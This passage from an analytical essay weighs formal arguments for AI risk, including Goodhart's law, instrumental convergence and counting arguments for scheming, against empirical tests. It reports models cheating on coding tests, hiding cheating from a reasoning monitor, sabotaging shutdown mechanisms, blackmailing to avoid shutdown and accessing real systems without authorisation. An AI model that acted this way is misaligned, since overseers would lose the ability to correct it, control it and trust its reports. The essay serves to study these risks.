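Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, set out to remove the independence assumption. They first let value and error be jointly normal, which allows the two to be correlated. If a is the variance of value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then among candidates scoring above a high threshold m, mean value is about

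(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half of m, as in the funder's first case. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which makes the fraction positive. Stricter selection then always raises value, which they call benign.

The assumption about variances is easy to overlook, and without it the conclusion can reverse. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and stricter selection steadily lowers value. But a + c is also the covariance between value and score, so in this case the two were negatively correlated before any selection, and few people would have chosen that score as a proxy.

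The more serious limit is the assumption of a joint normal distribution, which excludes the extremal variant because it makes the average relation between score and value the same at the extremes as in the middle. The abstract says that for light-tailed value and error, dependence "does not change the nature of Goodhart's effect". That is too broad, since the proof covers only the jointly normal case, and in the example from Kwa and colleagues, value and error are light-tailed and dependent but the result is not benign.

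The second case has a much worse outcome. Value is positive, with an average of 1, and the error has a heavy tail and tends to be larger when value is smaller. Very high scores then come from very large errors, which come mostly from candidates with almost no value. For one setting of the tail, candidates who score above 100 have a mean value of about 0.0001. A lighter tail would help if error and value were independent, but here it makes the mean fall faster, to about 0.000001, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence that value is tiny.

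So dropping independence does not favour either side. The outcome depends on how error and value are connected, which makes the extremal, causal and adversarial variants relevant again. For instance, a proposal written to manipulate its reviewers will tend to have a large error and a low value.

### A penalty with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, thought Skalse and colleagues' definition was too strict to be useful, since almost no proxy could satisfy it in practice. Designers usually choose a proxy because it works for ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good guide to commuting time as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define a proxy by its correlation r with the true reward under some base policy, such as a model of human driving. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy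 in a way that leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

They then propose a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence. For each combination of situation and action, the ratio is how often the new policy reaches it divided by how often the base policy does. The divergence is the average of (ratio − 1)² under the base policy. It penalizes making rare events more common far more than KL does. If an event goes from once in 10,000 to once in 100, KL rises by only about 0.04, but the chi-squared divergence rises by about 0.98.

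With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and with D as the square root of the divergence, the guarantee comes to this:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × D)/r

Suppose r is 0.6, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.8, and D is 1. A policy that gains 0.9 on the proxy must gain at least 0.17 in true reward, but one that gains only 0.7 might reduce true reward. The penalty can be smaller when the correlation is higher. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, sets the penalty's strength at √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation.

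Laidlaw and colleagues tried the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and training from human feedback. In all four, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but the correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy alone. Penalizing the policy for differing from the base policy in how often it reached each situation gave higher true reward.

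The result from Laidlaw and colleagues is compatible with the more pessimistic theorems. It restricts which improvements count, whereas Skalse and colleagues asked for a proxy that is safe under any improvement. It also uses a different penalty from the KL penalty, which Kwa and colleagues showed fails. The result still requires the correlation to exist, so the variances must be finite, and many heavy-tailed errors don't have finite variance.

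The guarantee has limits. Because chi-squared grows so quickly, the new policy can't become vastly more likely than the base policy to reach any situation. The method therefore suits cases where the base policy is already capable, and helps less when someone wants a system to do things that no existing system does. It also requires estimating r, which takes at least some observations of the true reward. The guarantee holds only for a fixed environment, so it doesn't cover the adversarial variant. If other drivers learned to exploit the cautious robot cars, for example, the designer might learn very little from the old correlation.

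### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions, and an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for whatever objective it has. They prove a lower bound on the number of bits (yes-or-no answers, in effect) that the designer must supply:

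bits ≥ d/p

The quantity d grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. Intuitively, the designer is writing a contingency plan. If any particular safe outcome is achievable only one time in a million, the designer has to describe about a million of them before the agent can expect to reach one.

The size of the bound depends heavily on its inputs. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, the designer wants at least 0.5, and an agent with an unrelated objective would deliver about 0.01. Then d is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, which is under 300 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues, discussing an agent that maintains a company's software, speak of millions or billions of terabytes because they assume that it takes terabytes to pick out even one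 safe outcome. That assumption implies that safe outcomes are almost unimaginably rare among the possible ones.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that rewards are independent across outcomes, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes, where the agent generalizes perfectly within a cluster and not at all between clusters. They argue that the number would stay huge, but this argument also assumes that similar outcomes are achievable or unachievable together. Since modern AI systems are built to generalize, critics should focus on how the theorem treats generalization.

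The second assumption is that the agent is highly competent. Limiting how hard the agent optimizes reverses the result. Marklund and colleagues prove that however few bits the designer can send, some combination of proxy and level of optimization beats doing nothing useful, as long as some of the uninformed policies are better than others. They call this Goldilocks' law. They also say that developers often stop training early and then deploy systems whose parameters no longer change, and they leave the safety of such systems to future work. Marklund and colleagues therefore already acknowledge the objection that the theorem doesn't cover trained systems.

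If objectives generalize well, extremal Goodhart is less of a danger. Marklund and colleagues also describe a case of causal Goodhart, in which an agent that manages an electricity grid edits the simulator that tests its code so that the code keeps passing. This would be just as troubling even if the rewards of different outcomes were closely related.

### Where the critics stop

It is hard to find a critic of these theorems who also dismisses the worry about proxies. The researcher who denied that attributes vary freely left the outcome of the race open. Laidlaw and colleagues rejected an earlier definition of reward hacking because they wanted a better way to prevent it. Readers who called independence unrealistic mostly expected real errors to behave worse than independent noise. One pointed out that smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but would not in a world full of artificial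 faces.

The contrast with power-seeking probably arose because few people could have thought that the worry about proxies rested on the proofs. People had seen schools drill students for exams, and game-playing programs collect points without finishing the race, long before anybody proved a theorem about proxies.

It is also possible to read too much support for the risk argument into a formal result. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) correctly argue that there is always a gap between intention and behaviour, because training never satisfies its objective exactly and nobody can specify exactly what they want. They add that the strong form of Goodhart's law "plausibly represents the default" under heavy optimization, because the gap is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. But a formally narrow condition can still be common in practice, as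 a critic of counting arguments would point out, and the theorems do not show how often real gaps meet it. Maier and colleagues have a stronger reason for recommending a limit on optimization. Nobody can tell in advance where the breaking point lies, which would justify caution even if the benign case turned out to be the usual one.

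## Checking whether the refuted version is the one defenders hold

Refuting a formalization counts against a worry only if someone's argument for that worry relied on the formalization. Critics can mistakenly refute a version that nobody relies on, but defenders can also wrongly disown each version as soon as a critic refutes it. Because the defender says "That was never my argument" in both cases, the simplest way to tell them apart is to look up what the defender had written before the criticism appeared.

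*Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to the AI pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says the two are hard to answer because they "do not cleanly lay out their premises". On the other side, Harlan Stewart, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), complains that the AI industry attacks weak versions of its critics' arguments without saying which critics it means. Both complaints describe a real problem, since nobody can check a position if its premises are unstated or its holders are unnamed.

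### The coffee robot

In 2019 Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an opinion piece, "Don't fear the Terminator", arguing that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they "conflate intelligence with the drive to achieve dominance". Some people no doubt do this, but Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even though it has no drive to dominate anyone. When LeCun posted the piece on Facebook, a reader told him he had never addressed this argument directly. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019) reproduces the discussion that followed, one of the few in which prominent researchers argued the point in public.

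In a toy decision problem from Stuart Russell, a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human may switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the human has a 2% chance of switching the robot off. The expected value is 0.98 if the robot leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so the optimal policy is to press it. Russell said that nobody could address this point because it was "a simple mathematical observation".

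LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics, but he said it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and stupid enough to leave out safeguards. He compared it to warning that cars without brakes will kill people. In the toy problem, a safeguard could be a penalty of 0.05 for pressing the button. Pressing is then worth 0.95, and the robot leaves the human alone. But if the human becomes 10% likely to switch the robot off, leaving the button alone is worth 0.90, so the robot presses it. A penalty above 1 would stop the robot from pressing this button whatever the human did, but it would not cover other ways of stopping the human. Another participant, Richard Mallah, objected that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective.

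Zador asked who had said that switching off the human was optimal, since humans might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Russell was right about his own model, which contains no retaliation. But Zador was doubting the bridge claim, and a correct result within the model doesn't support that claim.

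LeCun concluded, "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such." The toy problem could neither prove nor disprove a claim that strong. He based it on separate premises about designers, not on a flaw in the model, so he did not commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent. In his view, designers would include safeguards, could revise a machine's objectives when problems appeared, and could build other machines to police the bad ones.

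Russell gave two counterexamples to those premises. The first was that Facebook itself had once maximized clicks. LeCun answered that it had stopped years earlier, which tended to confirm that capable people do choose bad objectives. The second was that nobody had designed fossil fuel companies to threaten the climate. LeCun replied that societies always correct their incentives as side effects emerge. He then narrowed the disagreement to the risk of inadvertently building powerful systems with bad objectives that nobody could modify. That position is easier to defend than the claim that such threats must be designed.

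Omohundro had given Russell's version of the argument in 2008, and Russell had used the coffee example in an earlier magazine interview. In that interview he said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve itself, but the toy problem shows this for only one goal in one environment. He was therefore defending the general claim with a certainty justified only for the narrow one. Turner, in his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, thought the participants should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system learns to seek it. Yoshua Bengio, who kept summarizing each side for the other, came closest to this question. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem of machines' values, while Russell was not.

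### Counting schemers

In their essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope quote the argument they dispute. It comes from Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs*, which examines whether training will produce systems that feign good behaviour to gain power later.

In the argument, developers train a system by rewarding it for collecting gold coins. A system that is not scheming does well only if it has a fairly specific goal, which could be gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any long-run goal, because its best plan is still to collect coins now and wait. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, and other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

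Belrose and Pope replied with an argument of the same form that leads to a false conclusion. A network that has learned the real pattern in its training data has to behave in a specific way on new data, while one that has only memorized the data can do anything. There are therefore more memorizers, so by this argument we should expect training to select one. Their example is the addition network Turner also used. There are about 10 to the power 430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem, and requiring the right answer on the training problems lowers that exponent by only about 4,267, yet the network learned to add.

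Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for failing on held-out data, which produced networks that were almost perfect in training but no better than chance on new examples. These networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training avoids the bad solutions even when they are nearby.

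This is a convincing refutation of the argument as Belrose and Pope first state it. But Carlsmith had already declined to rely on that version, which he called the strict counting argument. He wrote that he was not sure how to make sense of the inference, because it treats training as a random draw of systems. He compared it to arguing that nobody can build a car because most arrangements of car parts are not cars. He also pointed out that even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, a training step that halves the field would need only 100 repetitions to overcome the difference, and a large training run has far more steps than that.

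He relied on a looser "hazy" argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so without a strong reason to think that training won't select one, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He called this argument "unprincipled and informal". He said all this before the criticism appeared, so he didn't invent the distinction to escape it.

Belrose and Pope also responded to the hazy version, which Carlsmith had raised in comments on a draft. They answered that one could equally say there are lots of ways to memorize. Carlsmith replied that giving memorization some weight would have been reasonable before anyone had checked. He had compared training to a man called Bob choosing a restaurant in a town where most restaurants are Chinese. Learning that Bob plays golf, in a town with far more cinemas than golf courses, shows that he doesn't choose his leisure at random,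 but it is little evidence of where he eats.

Carlsmith has the stronger argument here, because a memorizer fails when tested on new problems, while a schemer passes, since passing is part of its plan. A commenter on the essay mentioned that CoinRun agents learned to go for the coin once researchers had moved it in a couple of percent of the training levels, which is further evidence that training doesn't pick goals at random. Another commenter replied that a system able to scheme would also have gone for the coin, and that CoinRun agents are nowhere near able to scheme. So the success of ordinary training is weaker evidence about schemers than about memorizers.

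Belrose and Pope nonetheless concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously was "perhaps 0.1% or less". A probability that low comes close to answering the worry, but the parallel with memorization cannot support it alone. They also needed positive evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they offered some briefly. For instance, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. That may be a good reason, but justifying 0.1% takes far more than a short paragraph. Carlsmith also pointed out that his report contains two arguments about the path training takes rather than about how many schemers there are, and the essay doesn't address them.

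The critics were responding to an argument that people do make, however. The online material for Yudkowsky and Soares's book explains why an AI might pursue something other than what its makers trained it for: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a superintelligent system ends up somewhere in a vast space of goals, only a tiny part of which is compatible with our survival. Its general statement of such arguments includes the condition that we have no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. People can easily drop that condition when they repeat the argument, which leaves the strict version.

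### What Hubinger counted

Evan Hubinger, another researcher who expects scheming, agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had always counted either the settings of a network's parameters or the programs that could produce a behaviour.

Programs exactly 100 bits long that have to fit some points lying on a line illustrate the difference. Suppose that drawing the line takes 20 bits and the program ignores the other 80. Then 2⁸⁰ programs draw the line. Suppose also that memorizing the points takes 60 bits and the remaining 40 determine what the program does everywhere else. Then 2⁴⁰ programs memorize the points, each computing a different function. There are therefore 2⁴⁰ memorizing functions and only one line, but the programs that draw the line outnumber those that memorize by 2⁴⁰ to 1. Hubinger counts programs, which predicts that networks will learn the real pattern, so the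 parallel with memorization does not refute this way of counting.

It may still favour schemers. In a talk he published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), Hubinger assumed that every sufficiently capable system needs the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so their lengths differ mainly because of how they specify their goals. Writing "gold coins, forever" takes fewer bits than writing out everything the designers want, and a system with that goal can work out from its knowledge of the world that it should behave well for now.

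It is harder to tell than in Carlsmith's case whether Hubinger had said this before the criticism. His talk defines simplicity by how much code it takes to specify an algorithm in the network's weights, which doesn't involve counting functions. But it then introduces "a counting argument", which compares how many systems belong to each class, and illustrates it with people who obey the Bible. There is only one Christ, who wants exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, who study the Bible and do what it tells them. There are a huge number of Pascals, who can care about anything as long as they expect punishment for disobedience. Counting parameter settings could not yield only one Christ, because different settings often produce identical behaviour, for example when two units inside the network swap places. Hubinger explained that he had been giving a high-level talk. The talk therefore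 contains part of his defence, but the rest revises the argument he gave there.

Turner's 2024 essay rejected both ways Hubinger might have been counting. If Hubinger was counting parameter settings, he had himself agreed that nobody understands them well enough to do it. If he was counting programs and giving shorter ones more weight, Turner thought the result was "totally irrelevant" to neural networks. The first objection is fair, and it leaves Hubinger without numbers. The second goes too far, since networks do seem biased toward simple patterns in some sense, and how well program length captures that bias is an open question. Belrose and Pope doubted that trained systems keep their goal in a separate slot at all, because training a whole network for its task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

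Turner evidently expected defenders to claim they had always known that the danger lay elsewhere. In a footnote meant "to stave off revisionism", he insisted that people really had worried that merely scaling up networks would produce schemers. He also noted that an argument need not have a better version, a point that defenders of any refuted argument should take seriously.

Turner's own conclusions need the same care. He wrote that his criticism "doesn't prove that scheming is impossible". He also restricted it to systems that companies train to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback, and left out systems that they deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter described a system trained for a very long time on rich tasks until it learned to pursue outcomes in general, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea. These statements only remove support for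 expecting scheming. He goes further when he claims that the probability of scheming "plummets" without the counting argument, which is true only for someone whose belief rested largely on that argument. Carlsmith said that an argument of this general kind accounted for "a decent portion" of his belief, so his estimate might fall a lot, but only if the hazy version of the argument fails as the strict one did.

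### One goal or a hundred

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed a different premise. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes an argument that catastrophe is inevitable. In this argument, AI companies train a system on many kinds of task, power helps with nearly all of them, and the system therefore learns to seek power everywhere. Amodei says that this mistakes a vague conceptual argument for proof. He also says it tacitly assumes that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by cleanly calculating consequences. Anthropic's researchers had instead found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations and personalities from the text they learn from, and that later training mostly selects among these.

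Amodei still took the worry seriously and offered a "more moderate and more robust version" of it. In this version, models develop many strange behaviours, some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that people deserve extermination for how they treat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. Amodei denied that misalignment was inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles", but called it a real risk. Critics of formal arguments could reasonably follow his example, since he withdrew support from one argument, argued for less confidence than the people he was criticizing, and gave other grounds for concern in the same essay.

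Amodei's description of the argument's defenders is less satisfactory, partly because he doesn't name any of them. Yudkowsky replied that the number of things a superintelligence wants "bears zero relevance to anything". He said writers use the example of a machine that wants only paperclips because it is easier to explain, and that a machine that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred things, would be just as dangerous. Mowshowitz called Amodei's account a clear straw man and added that power is useful for any goal it doesn't directly contradict.

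The record mostly supports defenders on the number of goals. Bostrom's 2012 thesis covers a wide range of goals and never requires an agent to have only one. The utility functions in Omohundro's longer argument can have any number of terms. The single-goal machine was an illustration, but such a common one that readers could understandably mistake it for the theory.

The number of goals is irrelevant only if each one is extremely unlikely to be good for people. Yudkowsky said that the argument depends on none of the system's goals being a universe full of beings who enjoy life and care about one another, and that a hundred goals nobody has controlled are no likelier to include this than monkeys are to type Shakespeare in a hundred tries. Suppose each goal independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of being a suitable concern for people. A system with a hundred goals then has about a one-in-ten-million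 chance of having such a concern, and Yudkowsky is right that the difference hardly matters. If the chance is 5% for each goal, it rises to 99.4% for a hundred. Having such a goal wouldn't guarantee safety, since the others might outweigh it, but the number of goals would matter a great deal. Amodei's claim that models inherit humanlike motivations is a reason to think the chance for each goal is not tiny. Yudkowsky anticipated this and answered that learning from human text could make good values far more likely and still leave them very unlikely. That is possible, but it is the point in dispute, and the monkey analogy doesn't establish it.

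Yudkowsky's reply also leaves out the second half of what Amodei said, about how models pursue their goals. The number of goals a system has doesn't determine how it pursues them. It could pursue a hundred goals with ruthless calculation, or a single goal the way a conscientious employee would. Mowshowitz does address this. He argues that a system guided by virtues or rules would also have reason to gain power, and he expects the psychological complexity of today's models to disappear as they become more capable. That expectation may be correct, but it is a prediction about future training, so Amodei was entitled to ask for an argument. One reader who thought the charge of straw-manning was false rightly said that Amodei's real mistake was to call this a hidden assumption when his opponents had argued for it openly.

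### Agents that nobody can exploit

One of those open arguments, the longer version of Omohundro's case, was presented as resting on theorems. On this argument, an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximized expected utility, so capable systems will tend to become maximizers. In the online essay *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes the claim about exploitation. The famous results show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but they don't show that an agent that violates the axioms must choose a strategy that is worse than another available to it.

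Thornley focused on the axiom of completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or consider them equally good. Consider someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in teaching. A slightly higher salary in law wouldn't make them prefer it, as it would if they considered the two equally good. They might give up the better-paid law job for the teaching job, then give up the teaching job for a worse-paid law job, and end up with less than they started with. They can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who follows this rule still violates the axiom, because they still can't rank law against teaching, but they avoid the loss.

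Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Thornley had confused theorems about representing preferences with theorems about exploitation, and sketched how a trader could take money from an agent that breaks the axioms. The rule already blocks the simple version of that trade. John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more interesting reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), arguing that such an agent often has a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose an agent cares about two things that it cannot weigh against each other, and refuses any trade that makes either worse. Suppose also that it will soon be offered either a trade that gains 3 units of the first and loses 1 of the second or, with equal probability, the reverse. It gains nothing if it refuses both, but if it commits in advance to accept whichever comes, it expects to gain 1 unit of each.

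This is a real pressure towards behaving like a maximizer, but it depends on the agent foreseeing the trades and being able to bind itself. It is therefore a new argument, and it doesn't supply the theorem that Thornley said was missing. Defenders may offer it, just as Godden and Walton's proponent may look for other grounds, but they can't fairly say that nobody held the original version, because Omohundro stated it in a lecture.

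Thornley concluded that people in AI safety should stop claiming that such theorems exist. This removes some support for the risk argument but does not refute it. He did not think the danger was over, and he later proposed using incomplete preferences to design agents that would not resist shutdown. His criticism also does not affect the short version of the chess argument, because a robot can have good reason to keep playing chess without having a preference between every other pair of options.

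## Looking for the behaviour in trained systems

Researchers can find out whether a trained AI system cheats on tests or resists shutdown without a theorem, by putting it in a situation where it could do either and observing what it does. The result is evidence about the behaviour people worry about, but not necessarily about the mechanism a theorem uses to explain why that behaviour should be expected, such as optimal pursuit of a random goal or strong optimization of a flawed proxy. A test can therefore change how worried someone should be without answering the objections to the theorem.

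### Cheating on hard problems

The clearest evidence concerns Goodhart's law. Companies train coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, by rewarding them when automated tests pass. Passing the tests is a proxy for writing code that works. *Coding or Cheating?* (November 2026) examined how frontier models approached coding tasks that they solved only some of the time. Nearly every model tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, even though the researchers had hardened the environment against this. Some continued to do so after recognizing that they were in a benchmark.

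The study found attempts to cheat on tasks at the edge of the models' ability, so the results don't show how often an agent will cheat on everyday work, but they are more relevant to training. A model learns little from tasks it always solves or always fails, so developers have good reason to train it on tasks at the edge of its ability, where this study found cheating.

Exploit rates differ a lot between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports a rate of 13.9% for DeepSeek's R1-Zero and zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The two Claude models also completed more than 86% of the tasks, so a general lack of ability does not explain why they didn't cheat.

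However, a rate of zero applies only to the kinds of loophole tested. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 text games with four types of planted loophole, and found that how readily a model cheated in one setting did not predict how it would behave in another. Some loopholes were also easier to find than others, so a model with a low rate may have missed a loophole rather than declined to use it.

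These studies mostly measure behaviour, but one comparison also gives evidence about the mechanism. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised exploit rates from 0.6% to 13.9% in the benchmark that tested R1-Zero. Stronger optimization made the proxy less reliable, as it had in Leo Gao's 2022 experiments with small reward models. The comparison doesn't show whether errors have heavy tails, which Kwa and colleagues checked in reward models. Some of the cheating has little to do with random error. R1-Zero and OpenAI's o1 tried to change a task's constraints so that they could succeed, which is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

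Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that any evaluator reduces many human aims to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same. They call reward hacking "the inevitable consequence" of optimizing under such conditions, which is too strong. If two proofs get the same score, training favours the fabricated one only if it is easier to produce. Wang and colleagues add this premise, and it is plausible for hard problems, which the model may be unable to solve honestly. On easy problems, the honest solution may well be easier to produce.

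### From cheating to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a pretrained model information about ways of cheating, then trained it on real coding tasks that they knew had loopholes. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious people, reason about harmful goals, fake good behaviour and sometimes sabotage the code it was working on, although nobody had rewarded it for any of this. Further safety training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

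Most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared when the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although it still cheated. The theorems about proxies can't explain this, because the loopholes and the rewards were the same either way. A more natural explanation is that the model had learned from human text that people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways, and applied this to itself only when it took cheating to be wrong. The experiment is evidence about behaviour, and it suggests a mechanism much closer to Amodei's moderate case than to any of the theorems.

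The researchers supplied both the information and the loopholes, so the experiment shows that training can have this effect, but not how often it does. In a survey of the literature, Wang and colleagues also report evidence that seemingly harmless shortcuts can develop into deception and attempts to evade oversight.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Many of these studies rely on a model's chain of thought, which is what it writes before it acts. Training can make this evidence less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning.

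Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run where the grader could see the model's reasoning. Over the run, words associated with cheating appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of cheating were about as frequent at the end as at the start.

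The 61% is a fall in wording, and anyone who judged the run by wording alone would have thought the penalty was working. Suppose the model cheated 1,000 times at the start and, going by the signs in its solutions, 1,260 times in the same number of tasks at the end. It would have mentioned 888 of these cheats at the start and about 801 at the end, a fall of only 10%, while the number it did not mention would have risen from 112 to about 459.

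This result bears on both the behaviour and the mechanism. The wording was a proxy for cheating, and it became a worse guide to what the model was doing when the penalty put pressure on it. The comparison run suggests that training without the penalty would probably not have had the same effect on the wording. Google described one small run that was not part of any product, so the exact percentages may not hold in larger runs.

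### Switching off a model in the middle of a task

The best-known tests of power-seeking come from Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. In 2025 it reported that some models would sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. While a model worked through maths problems, a message warned it that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the mechanism, sometimes even when instructed to comply. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* investigated why by running Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several versions of the test.

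| What the instructions said | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| Solve the problems, and allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Solve the problems (shutdown comes only after the task) | 100% |

The 7% is less serious than it sounds, because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to submit answers early or save work. Some failures in the second version were more serious, such as trying to rename the shutdown file. The clearer instructions also brought o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, to full compliance. Palisade had tried clarifying its own instructions without eliminating the resistance, and Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording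 worked less well.

Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance more simply than an innate "survival drive" does. That is probably right, but Omohundro's chess robot doesn't value survival for its own sake either, only as a means to playing more chess. Gemini's reasoning was similar. When it failed to comply after a warning, it wrote that it had to complete its task, or at least avoid losing its answers. The last row of the table also fits this explanation, since a system that has finished its task loses nothing by shutting down.

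A commenter on the post made much the same objection, adding that nobody can write a separate instruction against every harmful means a system might think of. The reply was that the tests were evidence only of a narrow tendency to avoid shutdown when it would interfere with the task at hand, not of a general one that training might instil whatever the task. The commenter answered that the narrow tendency is enough to support the worry, because a system that thinks harder will notice that the same means help with more and more tasks.

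The commenter is right about what the informal argument says. The tests give that argument modest support by showing that a model can recognize that shutdown obstructs its task and act on this. They don't test the theorem's mechanism, because the goal came from a user's instructions rather than a random draw. A clear instruction was enough to counteract the tendency, which is compatible with Omohundro's definition of a drive. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because even 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 in 1,000, and the model often suspected that it was in a test. In 89% of the failures that followed an advance warning, it questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real puzzle.

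### Wider tests for power-seeking

Tests that cover more situations find some power-seeking, but not much. *SysAdmin* (2026) gave models a range of system administration tasks and used a language model as judge. The judge found power-seeking in 1.82% of the tasks, and the researchers confirmed 40 cases when they checked its verdicts. They also tested their method by instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to seek power. This showed that the method could detect overt power-seeking, but not that it would detect a subtler kind. *SysAdmin* overstates its findings when it treats the 40 cases as validating the threat that people will lose control of AI, because seeking extra power during a routine computer task falls far short of what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

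Wiedermann-Möller and Dung (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested whether models would break an instruction when doing so was useful for some goal. They ran ten models a total of 1,680 times on realistic, low-stakes tasks and scored the runs mainly by the final state of the environment. Most models occasionally broke instructions in this way. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, compared with 20% under an even spread, and three tasks accounted for 84.9%. This suggests that a model's training and the details of the situation matter more than anything that all goal-directed agents share. Some versions of the tasks changed how useful the forbidden step was or blocked the honest route, so the study also bears on why models break instructions.

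*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) studies the mechanism more directly by following one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. It scores saved versions of the model on six kinds of instrumental behaviour. It also responds sensibly to Gallow's criticism of the instrumental convergence thesis, stating that such critiques "do not dissolve the safety concern, but they change the empirical burden".

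Some misbehaviour doesn't look like power-seeking. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their 2025 experiments, in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown, and then describe newer models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers. Avoiding shutdown is a standard instrumental goal, but a model that coaches a whistleblower may be acting on something more like a moral conviction. These case studies show that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they do.

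### Incidents on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told in their instructions they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that what they saw was simulated. After further study, it decided that the incidents involved two kinds of misalignment: recklessness in pursuing the assigned task, and biased reasoning, in which the models explained away signs that their targets were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the task.

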